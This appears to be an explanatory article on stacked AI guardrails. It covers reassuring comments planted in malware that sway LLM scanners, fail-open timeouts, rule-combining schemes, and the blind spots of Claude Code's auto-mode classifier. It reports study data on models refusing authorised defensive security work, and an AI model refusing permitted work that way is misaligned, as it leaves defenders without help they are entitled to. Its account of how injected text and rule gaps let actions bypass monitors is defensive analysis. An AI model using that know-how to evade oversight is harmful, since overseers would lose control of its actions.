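Twenty reassuring comments cut the detection rate of the previously best model from 90% to 67%, but raised it for four other models. The average across all seven barely changed with 20 comments (68% to 67%) and rose to 75% with 1,000, because most of the models began to treat so much reassurance as suspicious.

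Cloudflare puts more weight on how much of the file the comments occupy. Detection averaged 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of the file, and about 98% when they made up more than a quarter. File size probably explains much of that gap, because the same few comments fill a smaller share of a large file, and the models rarely found malware in large files even without planted comments. Without them, the models caught 17.6% of scripts over 3 MB and 94.1% of those under 100 KB. Adding 20 comments lowered detection to 12.3% in the large files and raised it to 99.0% in the small ones. These changes are real, but much smaller than the difference between 53% and 98%.

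With 1,000 comments, some frontier models returned garbled text or declined to answer. Cloudflare warns that a scanner that needs a verdict in a fixed format may then never issue a block. The company excluded malformed answers from its comparison by comment share, so those percentages omit cases where the scanner got no usable answer.

None of this affects conventional static detection, which examines code without running it or asking a language model. In the passage Schneier quotes, Socket lists several methods that still work, including rules that match known patterns, measurements of how random a text looks, and analysis of a program's structure. Cohen's file contained plenty that such tools could detect. The package supposedly contained only type definitions (descriptions of data that do nothing on their own), but it started a script on installation and executed a huge scrambled string.

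### Models that refuse too much, or scanners that misread refusals

One explanation is that the model and its filters refuse legitimate security work too readily. The best evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders with permission to do the work, so every refusal was a false refusal.

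Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that the models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was much higher for some essential jobs:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

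Requests were 2.72 times as likely to be refused when they contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Students' statements that they had permission also made refusals more likely, contrary to what the Scale team had expected. When the team rewrote refused requests without those statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treat a claim of permission as confirmation that the task is dangerous.

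The comparison by vocabulary is weaker evidence than the rewriting test, because requests with attack-related words may also be riskier. The models tested were older ones, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and current models may refuse more or less often. The researchers identified refusals by matching typical phrases, and their count included answers that only advised the student to consult a professional.

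Cohen and ESET put more of the blame on the scanning pipeline. Cohen argues that a refusal is a null result, so the file should then go to static analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or a person. ESET likewise recommends further checks whenever a model returns no output, and says no single model should have the authority to declare code safe.

The pipeline needs fixing at any refusal rate. Even a model that never refused would sometimes crash or return garbage, and a scanner that approves packages when it gets no verdict would still install the package. But the refusal rate determines how much work the fix creates for analysts. Suppose a company scans 1,000 packages a day, the model refuses 2% of them, and an analyst needs half an hour to review each refused package. The reviews would take 10 hours a day. If the model refused as often as Scale's models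 refused malware analysis, they would take more than 170 hours a day.

Blocking every package that causes a refusal would take less work than having people review them all, but it would also stop legitimate packages, such as a moderation tool that contains a list of forbidden words. Human review gives attackers another opening. ESET warns that attackers could deliberately push AI agents towards actions that need human review and benefit from the delay.

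Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code. This is easy, but it destroys evidence of attempts to manipulate the scanner, which Cohen regards as a warning sign in themselves. Fetterman notes that planted text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. A scanner should therefore search the comments for planted text before deleting them, for the same reason that the location filter has to run before names are removed. Attackers can also plant text outside comments. Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones as well, though this removes names that help to explain legitimate code.

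Developers can also clearly mark the file as material to analyse and tell the model to follow no instructions inside it. Cohen recommends this but points out that models can't reliably tell their instructions apart from the file's contents. The marking would help even less with an outside filter that reacts to the whole input. Campbell would rather have the system establish permission than rely on a sentence in the prompt. A provider could then relax the filter for security teams, but it would have to verify who they are, and anyone who stole one of their accounts would get the relaxed filter too.

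Keeping the older tools running may be the cheapest protection. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), Juraj Janosik of ESET argues that some security layers that don't use AI may be more economical and reliable than complex models. ESET has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such layers, but Cohen's list of suspicious signs supports him in this case.

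### A wrapper that cuts off access

A content filter at least returns a refusal that an engineer can find. *The Price of Safety*, the September 2026 study in which a reranker failed on every question, shows how a check can lose access to what it is supposed to check.

The agent in the study extracts facts from each message in a conversation and stores them. When someone asks a question, it fetches the ten memories most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Three of the four defences check each message before the agent saves anything from it. Sanitisation looks for eight suspicious patterns, provenance checking blocks messages that didn't come from the user, and anomaly detection uses a language model to flag suspicious messages. The fourth defence, the reranker, acts when the agent fetches memories. It uses a model to assess each memory and drops those rated untrustworthy.

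Each defence is a wrapper, software that surrounds another component and passes requests through to it. When the reranker was tested alone, it wrapped the store directly. In the stack, the defences wrapped one another, with the store at the centre. The failure occurred because the reranker was written to wrap the store directly, but in the stack it wrapped another defence.

Programmers often write code that catches such an error and carries on with a default. If the reranker had done this and passed on all ten memories unchecked, the agent would have answered as usual and the reranker would have recorded no wrongly dropped memories. A perfect defence would have produced the same numbers, because the study used only harmless conversations. Sanitisation and provenance checking did run, and each blocked none of the 2,250 messages it checked. Readers therefore can't tell from a zero in the results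 whether a check found nothing or never ran.

A default of passing on no memories would have been easier to notice, because the agent would have failed most ordinary questions. But each run also included 55 questions that the conversation doesn't answer, and an agent with no memories could do very well on those because the correct response is to admit that it doesn't know.

An earlier version of the study contained silent faults, and all its numbers looked plausible. If a call to the checking model still failed after several attempts, the code recorded the message as benign or the memory as trustworthy. That version also used one model for the baseline's answers and another for the reranker's verdicts and the answers in its test. A later comparison showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 percentage points of the 4.4-point drop in accuracy that had been attributed to the reranker.

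The repaired reranker looks through the wrappers until it reaches the store. This repair was enough here because the other defences only check messages before the agent saves them. In a stack with a second filter on fetched memories, the same repair could let the reranker bypass that filter.

Counting verdicts is a more general remedy. Each run has 750 messages and 255 questions, and each question retrieves ten memories, so anomaly detection should return 750 verdicts and the reranker 2,550. The new code checks these totals and stops the run if a call fails. This requires logging every model call and restarting any experiment that stops. The totals show that each check returned a verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

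With the fault repaired, the four defences together did not detectably reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.4), but Pritom Bhowmik, the study's author, doesn't count this as a benefit. Anomaly detection had blocked one message in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent later saved. Differences between memory stores can also change accuracy when nothing is blocked, as in one conversation where it rose by 9 points under provenance checking.

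The stack used 4.5% more tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for models. Anomaly detection alone added 1.5% and the reranker alone added 3.0%, so the combined increase was the sum of the two. The stack also withheld at least one memory from 8.0% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 memories that the reranker had dropped when running alone and found good reason to drop only two. Most of the losses didn't change the answer, so the accuracy score doesn't reflect them. The study included no attacks, so its figures show how the stack affects harmless traffic but not how well it protects against attacks.

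### When a slow guardrail becomes an absent one

A business with customers waiting can't stop when a check fails, the way an experimenter can stop a run. *Set up guards*, from the software company Grafana, describes two defaults for this situation in its guardrail service. The customer's application sends each request to the service before calling the model and, by default, waits up to 5,000 milliseconds for a reply. If the guard request fails, the default is to "fail open", meaning the application calls the model anyway.

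Suppose the imaginary shop uses this service with a guard model that normally takes one second to check a message. On the first day of a sale, messages pile up and a check takes six seconds. The application stops waiting after five and sends the customer's message to the model. The guard model may classify the message as abusive a second later, but that result arrives too late to block it, and the customer has still waited five extra seconds. If every message takes this long, the shop has no working guardrail on its busiest day, and its staff may notice only that replies are slow.

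One slow check can also disable a fast one. Grafana's documentation suggests a common arrangement: a pattern filter masks e-mail addresses and phone numbers, then a guard model checks the masked text. The service returns the masked copy and the verdict in the same response, so if the guard model is too slow, the application should receive neither, even if the masking took only a few milliseconds. The unmasked message would then go to the application's main model, and a test of the masking alone would not reveal the problem.

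The stored record could make the fault harder to find. Grafana can also mask conversations before storing them, but this can't change what the model's provider has already received. An engineer reading the saved conversation would see placeholders, even though the provider had received the phone number.

Customers can change the setting so that the application fails closed. The slow guard model would then stop every message on the day of the sale, including harmless questions about delivery times, even if the main model and the masking filter were working perfectly.

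Adding guardrails makes such failures more frequent. If each of n guardrails fails to answer a share q of requests, and the failures are independent, the share of requests with at least one missing verdict is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If four guardrails each fail independently on 0.5% of requests, at least one fails on about 2% of requests. The shop turns those customers away if all four guardrails fail closed, and serves them with at least one check missing if all four fail open. The setting doesn't change how many requests are affected. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because guardrails that share a server or a model tend to fail together. An average of 2% could then consist of long periods without failures and an occasional hour in which every request goes unchecked if the guardrails fail open, or unanswered if they fail closed.

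A guard model usually needs more time for a long message than for a short one, so a fail-open system may skip the messages that most need checking. With a longer time limit, more checks would finish and fewer requests would go unchecked, or be refused if the system fails closed, but customers would wait longer whenever a guardrail broke down.

Grafana makes the opposite choice for stored conversations. If the storage service can't load its current masking rules, it applies the last ones it loaded. If it has none, it rejects the record and signals the sender to retry. Failing closed is reasonable here because a computer can resend a record a minute later, while a customer may give up. Reusing old rules works because a pattern for phone numbers rarely changes. The same approach wouldn't work for a guard model, because its verdict on one message doesn't apply to the next.

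A developer can also choose the setting according to what the request would do. The shop could set its guardrails to fail open for ordinary replies, where the worst likely result is a rude sentence, and to fail closed for refunds. If the fraud classifier timed out, the assistant would still answer Maria but hold her 40-euro refund until the classifier recovered or an employee approved the payment. The shop would need someone to work through the held refunds, and it would have to make each guardrail fail on purpose to test the settings.

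## Which decision wins when checks disagree

Guardrail verdicts can conflict even when they all arrive on time. In the imaginary shop, for example, the permission rule approved a refund that the fraud classifier blocked. A combining rule turns the verdicts into one decision, and the veto is one of several such rules.

### One command under seven rules

Programmers who let an AI agent work on their code have to decide which commands it may run. Git is a program that keeps a history of changes to code, and its push command sends those changes to a server, where other people may start using them. Suppose a programmer wants the agent to use Git but never to push, and writes two rules in this order: "allow git", then "deny git push". Both rules match when the agent tries to push, so the result depends on the combining rule, which determines the decision when matching rules conflict.

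- **First match:** the software reads the rules from the top and follows the first one that applies. The push goes through because "allow git" comes first.
- **Deny overrides:** any denial that applies wins, wherever it is in the list. The push fails.
- **Allow overrides:** any approval that applies wins. The push goes through.
- **Most specific rule:** the narrowest rule that applies wins. "Git push" covers fewer commands than "git", so the push fails.
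- **Veto:** one block is enough to stop a request. The push fails, as it does under deny overrides. "Veto" is the more natural word for filters and "deny overrides" for written rules.
- **Majority:** more than half of the checks must block. Here only one of two does, so the push goes through unless the programmer has decided that a tie counts as a block.
- **Unanimity to block:** every check must block. The push goes through.

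Deny-overrides gives the programmer the intended result here, but it fails if the agent should only read the history and the programmer writes "deny git", then "allow git log", because the first rule also blocks `git log`.

| Combining rule | "Allow git", then "deny git push": the agent pushes | "Deny git", then "allow git log": the agent reads the history |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Allowed | Blocked |
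| Deny overrides, veto | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow overrides | Allowed | Allowed |
| Most specific rule | Blocked | Allowed |
| Majority, with ties allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unanimity to block | Allowed | Allowed |

Only letting the most specific rule win produces what the programmer wanted both times. Letting the first match win would also work if the programmer put the exception at the top of each list, but every later edit would have to preserve that order. Specificity can't settle every conflict, because two rules can overlap without either being narrower. If one rule allows every Git command in a test project and another denies pushing in all projects, a push from the test project matches both, and the software needs a tie-breaking rule.

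Majority and unanimity rules suit filters better than written permissions, but only when the filters look for the same thing. A permission rule that returns "allow" grants something, while a filter that returns "allow" has only found nothing wrong. If the shop combined its fraud, abuse and personal-data filters by majority vote, fraud would get through whenever the abuse and personal-data filters found nothing wrong.

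### What the choice does to the error rates

Suppose the shop has three guard models that all look for fraud. Each wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and misses 20% of fraudulent ones, and their errors are independent. If each filter blocks a certain kind of request with probability p, the probability that at least k of n filters block it is

P(block) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

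where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j filters out of n. A veto sets k = 1, a majority of three sets k = 2, and unanimity sets k = 3. For harmless requests p is 0.02, and for fraudulent ones it is 0.8.

Under a veto, a harmless request gets an answer only if all three filters allow it, so the false refusal rate is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%. A fraudulent request gets through only if all three miss it, which happens in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. Under a majority, at least two filters must make the same mistake:

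false refusals = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

misses = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The last two columns of the table assume a million requests, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

| Combining rule | False refusals | Misses | Harmless requests refused | Fraudulent requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 2% | 20% | 19,980 | 200 |
| Veto | 5.9% | 0.8% | about 58,700 | 8 |
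| Majority | 0.12% | 10.4% | about 1,200 | 104 |
| Unanimity to block | 0.0008% | 48.8% | 8 | 488 |

A majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false refusals than a single filter, while a veto reduces misses but increases false refusals. Switching from a majority to a veto would stop 96 more fraudulent requests and turn away about 57,600 more honest customers, or 600 for each fraud stopped. That is far too many to prevent a fraudulent 40-euro refund, but it might be acceptable if each fraud emptied someone's bank account.

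The prediction used earlier to define an interaction effect multiplies the filters' separate verdicts, so it assumes any one filter can veto a request. If the filters decide by majority vote instead, every request that gets through despite one filter's block counts as an interaction effect, even though the developer intended that outcome.

### When the filters make the same mistakes

Three guard models are unlikely to err independently, especially if they learned from similar examples. To see what this changes, suppose that on a quarter of requests, chosen at random, the three filters behave like copies of one filter, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between the errors of any two filters is then 0.25. Under a veto, the miss rate becomes

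0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.8% = 5.6%,

seven times the rate for independent filters. The false refusal rate falls only from 5.9% to 4.9%. Under a majority both get worse: misses rise from 10.4% to 12.8%, and false refusals from 0.12% to 0.59%. Unanimity behaves like a veto in reverse, with misses falling from 48.8% to 41.6% and false refusals rising from almost nothing to 0.5%.

If the three filters were exact copies, every combining rule would give 2% and 20%, so the shop would be paying for two filters that add nothing.

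A majority vote can even do worse than one filter. Suppose the two filters in each pair miss the same 10% of fraudulent requests, and each of the three pairs misses a different 10%. Each filter belongs to two pairs, so it still misses 20%, but a majority vote lets through the full 30% that two filters miss. A veto would block all of these requests because the third filter catches them. Each filter's error rate is the same in all these examples, so a developer can't choose between a veto and a majority vote without knowing how often the filters fail together. That frequency may also differ between harmful and harmless requests.

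### What a broken rule does to the result

Designers of access control, the software that decides who may open a file or change a record, have dealt with conflicting rules for decades. In XACML, a language for such rules published by the standards body OASIS, the author of a set of rules also chooses the "combining algorithm" that resolves conflicts between them. In version 3.0, a rule can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" if it doesn't cover the request, or "indeterminate" if an error prevents an answer. Two of the algorithms, deny overrides and permit overrides, also track what a failed rule could have returned, so they treat an error in a rule that can only deny differently from an error in a rule that can only permit.

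Suppose the shop writes its refund policy in XACML, with one rule that permits small refunds for long-standing customers and another that denies refunds in cases of suspected fraud. The table shows the outcome when both rules apply, when the fraud rule crashes, and when neither applies.

| Combining algorithm | Both apply | Fraud rule crashes, other rule permits | Neither applies |
|---|---|---|---|
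| Deny overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit overrides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First applicable, fraud rule first | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| First applicable, fraud rule second | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Deny unless permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit unless deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Only one applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Not applicable |

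(The last algorithm works on whole policies, so the shop would have to put each rule in a policy of its own.)

"Deny unless permit" is less strict than it sounds, because a single permit defeats any number of denials. "Permit unless deny" follows the fraud rule when that rule works, but pays the refund if the rule crashes. "Deny overrides" and "permit unless deny" give the same result whenever at least one rule applies and neither fails, so testing only such refunds wouldn't reveal the difference.

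An "indeterminate" result leaves the decision to the program that requested it. The older version of deny overrides handled errors less consistently. An error in a deny rule produced "indeterminate", but an error in a whole policy counted as a denial. In a draft of version 4.0, OASIS removes the older versions, uses one set of algorithms for both rules and policies, and drops "only one applicable".

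Under deny overrides, the software may check the rules in any order without changing the decision. The order can still affect the instructions that accompany the decision, such as a requirement to notify someone, because the algorithm stops at the first denial. OASIS therefore also defines an ordered version, which gives the same decision but must check the rules in the order they are listed.

Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon Web Services, has only one rule for combining policies. It denies everything by default, a "forbid" always beats a "permit", and the order of the policies doesn't matter (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). In the paper's example, a to-do list application has one policy that lets any user create a list and another that forbids interns from creating one. When an intern named Aaron tries, the request is denied. Cutler and colleagues compare forbid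 policies to guardrails because adding a permit elsewhere can't cancel them.

But a forbid policy wins only if it runs without an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when it makes the final decision. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to customers with a fraud score above 80, and an old account has no score. The forbid policy fails when it tries to read the missing score, so Cedar ignores it and applies the policy that permits small refunds. With deny overrides in XACML, the same error would leave the refund undecided. Ignoring errors therefore makes forbid policies fail open, although permit policies still fail closed.

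One advantage of this is that a single faulty forbid policy can't lock out every customer it covers. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a description of the data before they are used. It would reject the shop's policy for reading an optional score without first checking that the score exists, and the shop could then rewrite the policy to forbid refunds to customers with no score as well. No comparable check exists for a guard model that times out under heavy load, so a stack that copied Cedar's treatment of errors would need another safeguard against missing verdicts.

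### Rules that never take effect

Many firewalls, which decide what data may enter or leave a network, use first match. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, classified what can go wrong between two rules in such a list. Write M₁ for everything the earlier rule matches and M₂ for everything the later one matches. The Git rules fit their definitions well:

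| Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | M₁ contains all of M₂, and the actions differ | "Allow git", then "deny git push" |
| Generalisation | M₂ contains all of M₁ and more, and the actions differ | "Deny git push", then "allow git" |
| Correlation | M₁ and M₂ overlap, neither contains the other, and the actions differ | "Allow git in the test project", then "deny git push in all projects" |
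| Redundancy | Removing one of the rules changes nothing | "Allow git", then "allow git log" |

Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing as an error because the later rule never takes effect. They treat generalisation only as a warning, since it is the normal way to write an exception. They also treat correlation as a warning, because the order of the rules determines what happens in the overlapping cases, even though nobody has stated what should happen.

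This problem also occurs under deny overrides. An "allow git log" rule never takes effect alongside "deny git", even at the top of the list. The mistake is usually less dangerous, though, because the useless rule is always an approval.

To find out how common these problems are, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules for a given set of security requirements. One exercise involved a single firewall and about 40 rules, and the other involved three firewalls and about 90 rules. A program then calculated the number of anomalies as a share of all rules.

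| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

These percentages overstate the danger, because redundant rules were common at every level of experience and don't change what the firewall blocks. Twelve people is also a small sample to divide into three groups. Even so, the experts had written requirements and only a few dozen rules to keep in order.

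Anomalies were more common with three firewalls partly because rules can also conflict across them. Within each firewall, the first matching rule decides, but traffic has to get past every firewall on its path, so any one of them can veto it. A correct "accept" rule on the second firewall has no effect on traffic the first has already dropped. Guardrail stacks often have this structure too, with a list of rules inside each check and a veto across the checks.

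Software can find shadowed firewall rules by comparing what each rule matches. It can't compare two guard models that way, because nobody can list everything a guard model would block. An allow rule placed before a guard model is easier to analyse because, if a match ends the checking, the rule shadows the guard model on every request it matches, whatever the model would have decided.

### Fixed rules that overrule a model

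A developer can also let fixed rules override a model's decision. Temporal, a company that makes software for running multi-step processes, shows how to do this for content moderation in its guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. A language model first classifies a text as "safe", "review" or "block". Fixed rules then check for contact details and banned keywords, and change the verdict to "block" if they find any. In Temporal's example, a user praises a product and leaves an e-mail address for anyone who wants a special deal. The model classifies the message as safe, but the system blocks it because a rule detects the address.

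The fixed rule can override the model only by adding a block, never by removing one, so adding the rule to a model can't increase misses or reduce false refusals. Temporal recommends the override mainly because persuasion has no effect on a fixed rule, whereas hostile text can manipulate a language model, and models sometimes make things up. The drawback is that the model can't correct the rule when it wrongly blocks a message. If the imaginary shop used this system, a customer who gave her e-mail address so that the shop could write to her about a broken kettle would get a refusal, even if the model correctly identified why she had included it.

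Temporal runs the model before the fixed rules and stores the reasoning from both. Running the rules first would give the same verdicts and cost less, because the model wouldn't have to run on messages the rules block. But with the stored reasoning, a developer can later collect the cases where the two disagreed and find out whether the model is too lenient or the rule too crude.

### Giving up a little of each requirement

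All the combining rules so far pick a winner. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) object in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* that the losing side may matter just as much. They imagine a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. One feature plans a fast route, and another makes the drone land when its battery falls below 10%. When strong winds drain the battery, the two features issue opposite commands. The patient may not get the organ in time if landing has priority, but the drone may crash if delivery does.

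Their alternative is to temporarily relax one or both requirements. The drone might keep flying until the battery reaches 5%, or slow down to save power and land at 8%. The operator limits how far a requirement can be relaxed, and an optimisation program looks for the smallest total change that makes the requirements compatible.

Chu and colleagues measure the change with a score for how far the drone is inside or outside the limit set by the requirement. If the drone has to stay above 5 metres and three readings show altitudes of 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, the score is −2, because its lowest altitude was 2 metres below the limit. A positive score means that the drone met the requirement with some margin.

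Simulations of two drones compared relaxing requirements with using fixed priorities, with 25 random scenarios per drone, each run four times. For the organ-delivery drone, the landing threshold could drop from 40% to 20%, but the delivery requirement could not change. The second drone had to avoid both another drone and the edge of its permitted area. Relaxing the requirements gave a better average score across both features for both drones. For the organ drone, however, the average was still negative, and fixed priorities gave the best score for whichever feature they favoured. A company that cares much more about one requirement than the other might therefore prefer a fixed priority.

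The imaginary shop could compromise in a similar way by giving the customer store credit until an employee has checked the fraud warning. This would work because money can change hands in stages. But a password is either secret or not, so a filter that let half of it through would protect very little. Compromises can also attract people who want what the compromise offers, such as a fraudster who would be happy with store credit. A stack that uses this method still needs an order of priority, because sometimes no acceptable compromise exists. When that happened in the drone experiments, the software carried out only one of the conflicting commands.

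### Permission rules in front of a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses several combining rules at once. It can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and the programmer can write rules that allow an action, deny it or make the program ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. This amounts to deny overrides, so "deny git push" stops the push even if "allow git" comes first in the file. A narrow allow rule also can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a programmer denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a rule that allows the harmless command for listing stored files has no effect.

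A denial in any settings file beats an approval in any other, which lets a company forbid something for all its employees. But on a computer with neither company-managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a user-installed add-on called a "mod" can approve an action that a deny rule forbids. Deny rules for shell commands (text commands to the operating system) can also miss a forbidden action written in another form, because they match the command as written. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program.

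In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, each action goes through three steps, and the first that applies decides:

1. The user's allow, ask and deny rules settle any action they match, with some exceptions.
2. The program approves actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
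3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

Commands that match an allow rule in the first step therefore never reach the classifier. If the rule allows only the project's tests, skipping the classifier saves time and probably does little harm. But a rule that allows any command starting with "python" covers any Python program the agent can write, including one that deletes a database. The classifier would then check minor commands while the most dangerous ones bypassed it.

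Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, which would mean 48% had a broad rule. If they are shares of only the users with an allow rule, the figure is about 24%. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

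Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is active and restores them when the user switches to another mode. The list covers blanket permission for shell commands, interpreters with any arguments, commands that run scripts through a package manager, and rules for starting other agents. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list will be incomplete. According to the documentation, auto mode left rules for the Monitor tool in force before version 2.1.236, although that tool also runs shell commands. Users who had allowed Monitor were therefore unknowingly letting those commands bypass the classifier.

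Narrow allow rules stay in effect and can still approve a harmful command if it contains an option or file name the user didn't think of. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on. The setting removes most of this risk, but commands that used to run immediately must then wait for the classifier, which might wrongly refuse them.

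The classifier has an order of precedence of its own:

1. A "hard deny" blocks an action whatever else applies.
2. A "soft deny" blocks it unless one of the next two applies.
3. An "allow" entry makes an exception to a soft deny.
4. A user's explicit request for the exact action also overrides a soft deny.

Suppose a company has a soft deny against force-pushing, which can overwrite colleagues' work on the server. An employee can add a personal "allow" entry for it, and the classifier should then let the push through. The company can prevent this with a hard deny, or with a deny rule in its managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier runs. The deny rule is firmer because the program enforces it in code, while a hard deny is a written instruction to a language model.

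A company can also weaken the classifier while trying to make it stricter. If it writes its own list of soft denies and leaves out the keyword that stands for the default entries, its list replaces all of them, including those against force-pushing and changing live systems. A test of only the new rule would pass without revealing that the defaults are gone.

### A second stage that can only overturn blocks

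When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described a classifier with two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step, and then confirms or lifts the block.

An action fails only if both stages block it, so this is unanimity to block. The second stage never receives an action that the first one allowed. It can correct a false refusal but not a miss, and whenever it wrongly lifts a block it creates a new miss. Adding it can therefore only lower the false refusal rate and raise the miss rate. The question is by how much, and Anthropic published figures from its own tests:

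| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage overturned about 95% of the wrong blocks. It also overturned about 11% of the correct blocks in the real cases and 4% in the artificial ones. It therefore distinguishes wrong blocks from correct ones fairly well, but the miss rate in the real cases still rose to more than two and a half times its former level.

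The value of this tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If the classifier reviews 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 safe actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both stages, wrong blocks would fall to 40 and misses would rise to between one and two. Users would avoid about 800 interruptions, but about one more dangerous action would get through. The resulting harm could range from losing a test file to losing a customer database.

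Without the second stage, auto mode would hardly be usable for long tasks, because it goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session or three in a row. At a false refusal rate of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions on average. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The arrangement also saves money because the slower stage runs on only a small share of actions. A second stage that rechecked approvals instead would reduce misses, but it would have to run on over 90% of harmless actions.

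The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own employees' work. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but the current documentation names Claude Sonnet 5 as the default, so today's error rates may differ.

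Anthropic's newer figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether the 17% has improved. In the largest test, published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. During each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no real project to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

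Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the effect of combining them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both stopped another 137. Requiring both to refuse a command would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous ones, while letting either veto it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If their errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that auto mode allowed, instead of six. Adding a human veto to auto mode would have raised the detection rate by little more than half a percentage point, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

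## Checks that depend on earlier scores, routing or context

Harmful text can get past a guardrail that works as its developers intended, either because the text never reaches the guardrail or because it arrives with other text that changes the verdict. An earlier part of the stack usually causes this. A prompt's score may determine whether the output filter runs, a router may select which guard model checks the conversation, and a search tool may add documents that the guard model must read with the message.

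### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

Jev's output review, described earlier, is a selective review, which spares the company a second check on every harmless question. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested it with these thresholds, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

```
Jev scores the prompt
├─ 0.9 or higher: block the prompt
├─ 0.3 to 0.9: the model replies
│   ├─ refusal: send it
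│   └─ answer: Jev scores the answer
│       ├─ 0.5 or higher: block the answer
│       └─ below 0.5: send the answer
└─ below 0.3: the model replies, and the reply goes out unchecked
```

Of the harmful prompts, 520 came from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and 200 came from the unsafe part of XSTest. The 250 harmless prompts came from the safe part of XSTest.

| Setup | AdvBench prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
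|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 349 of 520 | 178 of 200 | 3 of 250 | 0 |
| Input filter that blocks at 0.5 | 2 of 520 | 15 of 200 | 27 of 250 | 0 |
| Selective review | 3 of 520 | 37 of 200 | 10 of 250 | 79 |

Compared with the input filter, selective review refused 17 fewer harmless prompts but answered 23 more harmful ones. It needed 79 output checks, whereas checking every answer that got past the input block would have taken 293. The reduction would probably be larger in a real product, where most prompts are harmless.

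The risk lies in those same 214 answers. The study's counts imply that 11 of them were replies to harmful prompts, out of reach of any output check. If a share s of the answers to harmful prompts skips review, and the output check blocks a share d of the rest, it stops only

(1 − s) × d

of the total. Here 47 answers to harmful prompts reached this point and 11 skipped review, so even a perfect output check would have stopped at most 77%.

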